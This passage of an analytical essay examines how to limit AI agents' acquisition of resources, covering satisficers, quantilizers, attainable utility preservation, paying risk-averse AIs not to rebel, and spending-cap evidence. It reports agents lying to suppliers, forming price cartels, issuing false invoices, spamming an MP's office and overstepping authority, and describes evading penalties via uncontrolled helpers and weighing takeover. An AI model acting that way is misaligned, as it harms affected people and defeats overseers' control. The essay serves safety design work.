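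Ngo allows that a powerful system could have parts, but he argues that people aren't clever enough to specify the best parts and the best connections between them, so systems that learn their own structure will do better. He also argues that if many services need similar abilities, combining them will be more efficient. He adds that a system that learns new jobs as quickly as a person does wouldn't need retraining for each one, but it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

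Companies also face pressure to leave people out. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It might then combine the systems and give them a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Even if every service is bounded, something has to combine them. Ngo thinks an overseer that combines services for any task would need a broad understanding of the world, and would probably have to work for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If each call to a service costs at most $1, an overseer that can make 1,000 calls can spend $1,000 even though every service stays within its bound. The overseer is also the part that would notice the free trial and decide whether to use it.

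Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a system could compete, and neither offers an experiment that would settle this. Ngo accepts, though, that a very intelligent system made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with an unbounded goal. That gives companies a reason to use bounded services wherever a job divides well and to put their strictest controls on whatever coordinates the services.

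### Why "good enough" can still be too much

If a job does need a general agent, one idea is to make it less ambitious. A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. For example, a company could tell its research agent to accept any plan with at least a 90% chance of producing a good report.

On the earlier curve, P(b) = 1 − e<sup>−b/20</sup>, a 90% chance of success takes about $46, which is within the agent's $50 limit. But a plan that uses $1 million also has at least a 90% chance of success, and the satisficer's rule doesn't rank the two plans, so the agent may choose either.

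The agent's choice of plan then depends on how it searches. If it first considers ordinary plans that use few resources, it will probably stop at one of them. If it starts with the plans most likely to succeed, it will find the resource-heavy ones first and behave much like a maximiser. It might also start a helper that maximises the report's chance of success, since that plan is good enough too.

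A threshold can also be set too high for the budget. If the company asks for a 95% chance of success, the agent needs about $60, so no plan within the $50 limit is acceptable. A satisficer then has as much reason as any other agent to find another $10.

The designer could instead ask for the cheapest plan that is good enough. The agent would no longer choose the $1 million plan, but it would be more likely to take the free trial. The company's meter records no cost for using $46 worth of the trial, so that plan looks cheaper than spending the company's own money. Telling an agent to economise makes it use less only if the designer has priced everything it can reach.

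### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is the probability of each plan under a source of behaviour the designer considers fairly safe, such as human workers. It ranks the plans by expected performance, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses at random from those in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of what the workers would do.

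This limits how much more likely a harmful plan can become. If a plan has probability γ(a) in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

E<sub>quantilizer</sub>[c] ≤ (1/q) × E<sub>base</sub>[c]

Suppose that one human analyst in 10,000 would use a password they found in the company's database, and that each case causes $20,000 of damage. The expected damage from a human analyst is then $2 per job. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use the password in at most one job in 1,000, so its expected damage is at most $20 per job. This limit holds even if using the password is the best plan for the report, in which case a maximiser that could find the plan would use it every time.

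The quantilizer has an advantage over a meter because its bound covers harms that nobody has listed or measured. The bound gives less protection in the free trial case. If 30% of human analysts would sign up for the trial without asking, the quantilizer could sign up every time without exceeding the bound. A quantilizer draws its actions from its base distribution, so it avoids unusual misconduct much better than it avoids ordinary corner-cutting.

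The bound also limits only probability. If a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, one password theft per 1,000 jobs means ten thefts a day. The bound weakens further if the agent chooses separately at each step. After three steps with q = 0.1, a given sequence of actions can be 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Choosing a complete plan at the start avoids this, but agents are useful largely because they can work out their steps as they go.

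The designer must also give up some performance. With q = 0.1, the reports would resemble those of a good analyst, and the agent would rarely find a plan that no analyst would think of. Reducing q makes the agent more capable but loosens the bound in proportion.

### Penalising changes in power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) deals with acquisition more directly. Alexander Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorem, developed it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The designer gives the agent its real task and several auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. The agent loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue those other goals. In a simplified form, its score is

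R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

R is the score for the real task when the agent takes action a in situation s. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i after that action, and Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing. There are n auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

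For the research agent, the auxiliary goals could be unrelated jobs. The extra compute from a free trial would help with all of them:

| Auxiliary goal | Score after doing nothing | Score after opening the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find medical papers | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Write a computer game | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Plan a conference | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The average change is about 0.17, while the trial raises the report's chance of success by only 0.075. The agent therefore leaves the trial alone when λ = 1 but opens the account when λ is below 0.45. The penalty measures what the agent could do with the account, so it doesn't depend on the company's meter.

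The formula uses the size of each change, so losing power also counts against the agent. This discourages the agent from destroying things it might need for other goals. But the formula also penalises the agent for spending the $50 it was given, since it then has less for anything else. If λ is too high, the agent does nothing.

Turner and his colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds, where it worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent took a longer route to avoid getting a box stuck in a corner, and it didn't disable its off switch. In later experiments, AUP also reduced side effects in SafeLife, a larger game based on patterns of living and dead cells. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that the penalty can work when a program can estimate the agent's options fairly well, which is much harder when the agent has internet access.

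Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, found a more basic weakness. The penalty covers only the agent's own power, so the agent can avoid it by building something else to hold the power. Suppose the research agent creates a helper that wants only to improve the report and ignores all further orders. The helper opens 20 trial accounts and uses them for the report. The research agent can't direct the helper to find medical papers or plan a conference, so its scores on those goals don't change and neither does its penalty.

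If the agent could command the helper, the agent's own power would rise and the penalty would apply. AUP can therefore reward an agent for creating a helper that nobody controls, which is the opposite of corrigibility. The designer could include the helper's power in the penalty, but would have to define what counts as a helper. An ordinary program, a contractor the agent hires, and another company's agent could all do the same work.

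### Making an agent cheap to satisfy

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, instead accepts that an AI system will probably want resources, partly because many training tasks require acquiring them. It recommends training the system so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the last, then paying it to cooperate. The aim is for a system with the wrong goals to prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to take everything.

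The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup>

Here w is the AI system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α determines how quickly the utility of extra wealth falls. Utility never exceeds 1, however rich the system becomes. With α = 0.01, $40 for certain has a utility of 0.330, while a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, so the system takes the $40.

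Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Its main advantage here is that the system's current wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts. Many people become more willing to risk $100 as they get richer, but a system with this utility function would not.

#### Why $394 can outweigh everything

Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world. If it succeeds, its wealth is so large that its utility is almost 1, and if it fails, it gets nothing. The expected utility of rebelling is therefore 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects a payment of x dollars, but thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise. It prefers to cooperate when

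0.51 × (1 − e<sup>−0.01x</sup>) > 0.5

This requires x to be more than 100 × ln(51), or $393.18, which *Risk-Averse AIs* gives as about $394. A payment of that size already has almost the highest possible utility, so the system prefers the outcome with a 51% chance to the one with a 50% chance. For a system that values every dollar equally, even a guaranteed payment would have to exceed half the universe's resources.

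More generally, if p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment has to exceed

x = (1/α) × ln(p / (p − s))

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed if α = 0.01 | Payment needed if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.60 million |
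| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

The payment is inversely proportional to α, so dividing α by 10,000 raises the payment from about $394 to about $3.94 million. (The table's figure is slightly lower because the $394 is rounded up.) A system with the smaller α is almost indifferent to risk at stakes of around $1,000 but very cautious when the stakes are high enough.

These are present values. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million to about $1,000 a day. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that even the larger wage could be economical for a superintelligent worker. It also recommends paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the system's attitude to risk or its trust in them. If separate copies don't care about each other's wealth, the company has to pay each one.

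#### Would it take the free trial?

Risk aversion discourages theft when getting caught is likely enough. Suppose an AI system with α = 0.01 is due $394 and could secretly take another $50. If people catch it, it loses both. It would take the $50 only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.8%. A system that valued every dollar equally would accept a risk of up to about 11%.

But this design doesn't make the system want only what it has. If nobody counts the free trial and the system is sure that nobody will find out, it will take the trial, because more money is still slightly better. When neither taking the trial nor reporting it is risky, a reward for reporting has to be worth more than the $50 the system would give up, because risk aversion lowers the reward needed only when bad behaviour is risky.

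A system that is too risk-averse may also steal small amounts. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99% chance of getting $10 by stealing. When α, the level of risk aversion, is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the system cooperates. When α is 0.1, the expected utilities are 0.51 and 0.63, so it steals.

The system with α = 0.01 would also steal on the same terms if the amount were above about $70. If it were 99% sure of getting paid, however, it wouldn't give up its wage for a 97% chance of any amount of stolen money. Reliable payment therefore matters more than generous payment, because small differences in probability strongly affect the system's choices once the sums are large.

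#### Doubts about the bargain

The bargain fails when an AI system is nearly certain that it can take over. If it thinks rebellion has a 99.5% chance of success and cooperation has a 99% chance of being paid, no payment will persuade it to cooperate. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and proposes the bargain for earlier, less powerful systems, which could disclose their real goals or help make later systems safe.

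A cautious system might therefore wait until it was strong enough to succeed. A less cautious one might try too early and fail, giving people clear evidence of the danger. That evidence could be more convincing than an experiment in which a system accepted a payment to reveal its goals. But relying on such a failure risks the attempt succeeding. People could learn something more safely by letting the system spend money as it likes, within safety rules, and seeing what it buys.

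Paying for good work is also hard when nobody can tell whether the work is good. A company can check whether a program runs, but it may be unable to tell whether a plan for making future AI systems safe would work. The system could collect its wage for a persuasive but useless plan. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests delaying part of the payment until people can judge the work. With a five-year delay, the $394 becomes about $633. The system still has to believe that its developers will be able to judge the work by then, and will pay.

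Staying with its employer is also risky for the system, because the company might go bankrupt, change its policy or shut the system down by mistake. Over many years, these risks could add up to more than the risk of one escape attempt. The recommended utility function reduces this problem by making the system care mostly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, it would earn $400 in 40 days, and an escape attempt would put that pay at risk immediately.

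A separate problem arises if a system's final goal is human welfare and it is risk-averse about that too. It may care so strongly about avoiding terrible outcomes that it refuses a very beneficial instruction that slightly raises the chance of a disaster. *Risk-Averse AIs* also considers a system that tries to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. The paper recommends that companies not combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

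The biggest uncertainty is whether training would produce the right attitude to risk. Developers can offer a system small gambles with real money and reward the choices that fit the chosen utility function. These choices are easier to grade than something vague like good judgement. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to extremely high stakes.

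Those results are encouraging, but developers can't safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over the world. A system that already wants vast resources and understands its training could also choose the cautious gambles until its developers release it. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes to prevent this by teaching risk aversion early, which may be possible because the rule is simple, but its account of which goals a system learns first is speculative. If developers can shape a system's attitude to money this reliably, they might be able to give it better goals instead. The case for risk aversion is that it leaves more room for error. People may still be able to pay a system to cooperate even if it has the wrong goal and only roughly the right attitude to risk.

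### Written norms

Developers also tell their models in ordinary language how to treat resources. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, not to seek power in unauthorised ways, and to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about resources. It forbids a model to treat accumulating compute, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. This rule alone wouldn't stop the research agent from taking the free trial, because the agent would do so for the sake of the report. For that case, the Model Spec separately requires an agent to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the side effects and costs its user will accept.

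*Risk-Averse AIs* loosely describes both companies' aim as constrained instruction-following, and suggests that this fits better with risk aversion than maximising welfare would. It proposes that companies add risk aversion to these documents and use them in training. The two could support each other, since the documents specify which actions are out of bounds and risk aversion makes breaking those rules less attractive to the model when it might get caught.

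A written norm can cover resources that aren't metered. The company doesn't have to list every outside provider if the agent understands that it should use only the accounts it was given. A norm also lets the agent ask about unclear cases, whereas AUP would penalise even a useful account that the manager would approve.

But the agent has to interpret the norm correctly and care enough about it. "Stay within the scope of the task" might seem to permit a free trial that helps with the report. A company can remove this doubt by writing "do not open accounts without approval", but the agent could still misread the rule during a long job, or value the report slightly more than obeying. The real cases in Anthropic's classifier test showed that written norms and training don't always keep an agent in scope.

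## How much can an agent do inside its limits?

An agent that stays in scope and never opens an outside account can still do anything its limit allows. How much it can do depends on the task and the model it runs on, and changes as models get cheaper.

### What $300 buys in mathematics

Unsolved mathematics gives some of the clearest evidence that a budget restricts what an agent can do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularized. The agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It got one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247. The other four settled none.

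Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it settled five conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 together, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that produced nothing. The costs of the successes give a rough idea of what a tighter or looser limit would have allowed:

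| Limit per attempt | Successful attempts that cost no more | Conjectures settled |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 1 |
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $500 | 12 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 13 | 5 |

An agent that knew it had only $50 might have worked differently, so these counts are only a guide. They suggest that a $300 limit prevented three of the five results. But Astra also finished 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without settling any, so money wasn't the only constraint.

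The $300 limit was also wrong, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the meter used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that were stopped when the meter showed $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. In the same run, Astra settled a third conjecture before the meter reached $300, at a true cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score.

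Other people's agents weren't under this limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI's total spending on such work is hard to judge. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement in which OpenAI put the tokens needed to find solutions to an earlier set of ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem. That figure may leave out failed attempts, which made up nearly all the cost in Epoch AI's runs.

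### More tokens or better instructions

Extra tokens matter much less on jobs the agent can already do. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five software repairs, and it nearly always succeeded on four of them. The only exception among those four was one repair when the agent had just the original bug report and was set to reason briefly. It then succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 99% when it reasoned at length. Better instructions helped as much as longer reasoning. The agent's overall success rate was 99.6% with ten descriptions of the same bug that were more carefully structured.

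The same experiments show that a token limit and a dollar limit restrict different things. About 90% or more of the agent's tokens were cached input, text the provider had already processed and billed at a discount. The model's output was under 4% of the tokens but at least half of the bill. A limit of 2 million tokens therefore mostly restricts how often an agent rereads its own history, while a limit of $50 has much more effect on how much it writes and reasons.

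The choice of model can matter more than either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on one coding test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 a task and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. A $50 limit pays for six tasks with the first model and two with the second. If the company lets its research agent choose the model, it should base the limit on the price of the cheapest capable one.

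### Harm for a cent

These results concern hard tasks, where spending is a fair measure of what the agent achieves, but it is a poor measure of harm. At $25 per million tokens written, a 400-token email threatening a supplier costs one cent to write, the same as a thank-you email of that length.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails, billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had done, and earned nothing. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, started sending invoices after email providers blocked its messages. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices immediately.

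The agents spent only about $360 of their combined $2,100 on transactions, so halving the limit would probably have changed little. They also used about $2,800 of model time, more than all seven $300 allowances together, so the allowances evidently didn't cover that cost.

An agent can take some consequential actions without spending money. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. The dismissal may have been fair, but the number of tokens it used bore no relation to how much it mattered to the worker.

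### Limits on reversibility and effect

A company can limit the effects of an agent's actions as well as their cost. One kind of rule, like Malhotra's, lets the agent act alone only if someone could undo the result. Another caps a measurable effect, such as the total the agent may bill or the number of people it may contact.

| Action | A $50 spending limit | Only reversible actions | A cap on the effect |
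|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $60 data set | Blocks it | Allows it if the seller gives refunds | Allows it |
| Bill strangers $12,431 | Barely affects it | Allows it, since the sender can void an invoice | Blocks most of it, if the cap is on the total billed |
| Dismiss a worker | Doesn't affect it | Unclear: the shop can offer the job back, but the worker may refuse | Blocks it only if the cap is zero |
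| Send someone's medical details to a company | Doesn't affect it | Blocks it | One recipient may already be too many |

Reversing an action depends on somebody noticing it in time. The false invoices did no lasting damage because the experimenters were watching, but a stranger who had paid one would have needed a refund. Reversing actions also takes work, and an office could spend a month undoing a thousand mistakes.

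Caps on effects are harder to enforce than caps on spending. A spending meter only has to subtract a price, but enforcing an effect cap requires counting something that may happen outside the company and through several channels. A cap on emails wouldn't have counted the invoices, even though invoices also reach strangers' inboxes. Effect caps work best when a computer can total the effect before the action, as it can with the amount billed.

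The spending limit is still useful. Buying the wrong data set for $50 may be irreversible but matter little, so a rule about reversibility would be too strict. The spending limit handles this case without requiring any judgement.

### A thousand agents with $50 each

A limit on each agent does not cap the total that many agents hold. A thousand research agents with $50 each hold $50,000. The conservation law keeps the total from growing when one agent divides its own budget, but not when a thousand employees each start an agent separately.

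Groups of this size already exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in an evaluation joined the attack. If each of the 700 had been given $50, together they would have had $35,000 to spend.

Suppose the company is willing to lose $5,000 a day. It could cut each agent's limit to $5, but then none could do a difficult report. Or it could leave each limit at $50 and add a shared limit that stops all the agents once they have spent $5,000 in total. If an average agent spends $3, a normal day costs $3,000, which is below the shared limit. But 100 faulty agents could spend the whole $5,000 and stop the other 900. A separate shared limit for each team would prevent one team's faulty agents from stopping the other teams.

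To enforce a shared total, the meter must identify which agents share it. If it identifies agents only by their account names, a copy that starts under a new name gets another $50. The company should count spending against whoever pays for the agents, and assign identities from outside, as Malhotra's team does. The helper that nobody commands is also a problem, because the meter has to count its spending as that of the agent that started it.

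Even a perfect count within each company would miss harm that comes from many agents with different owners acting at once. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models tried to recover £350 for a customer whose train had been cancelled. The researchers intercepted every email, so none reached a real office, and another model wrote the replies. An agent running on Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament.

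If a thousand passengers used such an agent, that office would get 50,000 messages in 15 days, or over 3,300 a day. No passenger's agent would have spent much. Only the office, or a provider serving many of the passengers, could see the total. The experiment's author proposes developing tools to detect such automated floods.

The experiment doesn't show how common this behaviour would be. The researchers ran each model once, and their software prompted the agents to continue whenever they stopped. The simulated recipients also answered quickly, which may have encouraged more messages. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages, and none of the six models got the refund.

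### Why a spending cap isn't a cap on wealth

An agent that sells things can end up with more than anyone gave it. Suppose the research agent starts with $50, buys data, sells a summary of it at a 10% profit, and repeats this 20 times. What it can spend and keep depends on how the company words the limit:

| Rule | Total the agent can spend | Money it holds at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $50 in total | $50 | $55 |
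| Never let the balance fall below zero | $2,864 | $336 |
| After each sale, the company takes everything above $50 | $1,000 | $50 |

All three rules could be called "a $50 limit". The first caps spending, which stops the business after one round. The second limits the company's loss to $50 but lets the agent's resources grow as long as it makes a profit. The third keeps the agent's wealth constant, though the agent can still handle a lot of money over time.

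The second rule is close to the one in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper that introduced it, notes that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. In the current version, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It buys stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

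The instructions tell the agent that its bank balance at the end of the year is all that counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these balances and describes how the agents behaved, both alone and in an "arena" where they compete at the same location:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
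| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Astra multiplied its starting money by 31. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, so scores could still rise. The balances don't include the cost of running the models. A year with Astra costs $810, more than the agent's starting money, while a year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104.

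Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could control the rival's prices. An agent can gain power over others this way without exceeding any limit on its own spending.

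The most profitable agent was also honest, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high income. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. With so few models, it is hard to say how behaviour and income are related. The instruction to maximise a bank balance probably encouraged behaviour that a more ordinary instruction would not.

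### Earning real money

Agents have done much worse with real shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The Decoder reported that Claudius lost money in the first phase by giving discounts and selling below cost.

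Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks became rare after the agent, Claudius, was given newer models, better tools and fixed procedures. Claudius still could not make payments itself and had to check with a person before each purchase. Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that Wall Street Journal reporters ran a version with $1,000 and freedom to place orders of up to $80, and that the team stopped it after three weeks. Twelve $80 orders would have used $960 of that budget without breaking the per-order limit.

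Claudius also made or nearly made commitments that no spending limit would have caught. Without authority, it offered a member of staff a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. Signing would have cost nothing, but the business would have had to pay the difference if the price rose, so a rise of $1 a pound would have left it owing $400. (Another employee pointed out that the contract was also illegal under a 1958 US law.) To limit its losses, a company has to count commitments against the agent's limit when the agent makes them, as a meter reserves the full price of a call.

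Later trials gave agents more freedom and also lost money. A shop run by the AI agent Luna began with $100,000 in April 2026 and had just over $60,000 left after about five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop took in about $20,000 and spent about the same amount on the AI alone. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents started 15 real businesses of their own design, and each lost between $18 and $503.

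For now, a small starting sum keeps an agent's wealth small, because agents rarely profit from dealing with strangers. The simulated results suggest this could change, and a company can prepare by automatically moving surplus income out of the agent's account.

### The same $50 buys more each year

A fixed spending limit also lets an agent do more over time, as models get cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, $50 will buy next year what costs $250 to $500 now.

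Part of this fall comes from better methods and part from cheaper hardware and competition. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models and removed the effect of hardware prices, they estimated that better methods cut the price by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts hardware's contribution at a factor of about 1.3. For better methods, it estimates a factor of 3.22 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, so the yearly figure is quite uncertain. A limit on computing operations would loosen more slowly than a limit in dollars, because cheaper hardware loosens only the dollar limit.

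Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A $50 limit may therefore pay for fewer runs of the newest model but many more at last year's level of ability, which means the limit loosens first for abilities that people already know about.

The cost of finished work may not fall when the price of achieving a given test score does. A model that costs a fifth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens saves nothing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and adjusting for quality. None of its twelve estimates was precise enough to show whether the price had risen or fallen.

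This is weak evidence that prices have stopped falling. The token counts all date from July or August 2026, and the calculation applies them to earlier months, so it can't detect whether a model came to use fewer tokens. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest prices over the period in another set of studies. Even so, a company can't assume that its agents' work will become five times cheaper on schedule.

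### When to change the limit

How often the company should revise the limit depends on the rate of decline and on how much loosening it will accept. The second and third columns show how much it would cost today to buy what $50 will buy later:

| Yearly fall in price | After three months | After a year | Time until $50 buys twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | $66 | $150 | 7.6 months |
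| By a factor of 5 | $75 | $250 | 5.2 months |
| By a factor of 10 | $89 | $500 | 3.6 months |

Reviewing the limit every three months would keep its effective size from doubling between reviews at any of these rates. But one new model can halve the cost of a task in a day, so the company should also review the limit and the meter's price list before letting its agents use a new model. If the number of agents doubles, the shared total needs review too, even if prices haven't changed.

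Testing is better than relying on an average rate. The company can keep a few tasks that its agents shouldn't be able to complete for $50, such as breaking into a copy of its own customer database, and test each new model on them. If an attack that used to take $400 now takes $40, the company can lower the limit or remove a permission the attack needs. Lowering the limit alone may be a poor choice if honest reports still cost $45, because it would stop useful work and make extra money more valuable to the agent.

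Some limits don't need to fall when prices do. If the company chose $50 only because it can afford to lose that much on a failed report, $50 is still the right limit when models cost a tenth as much.
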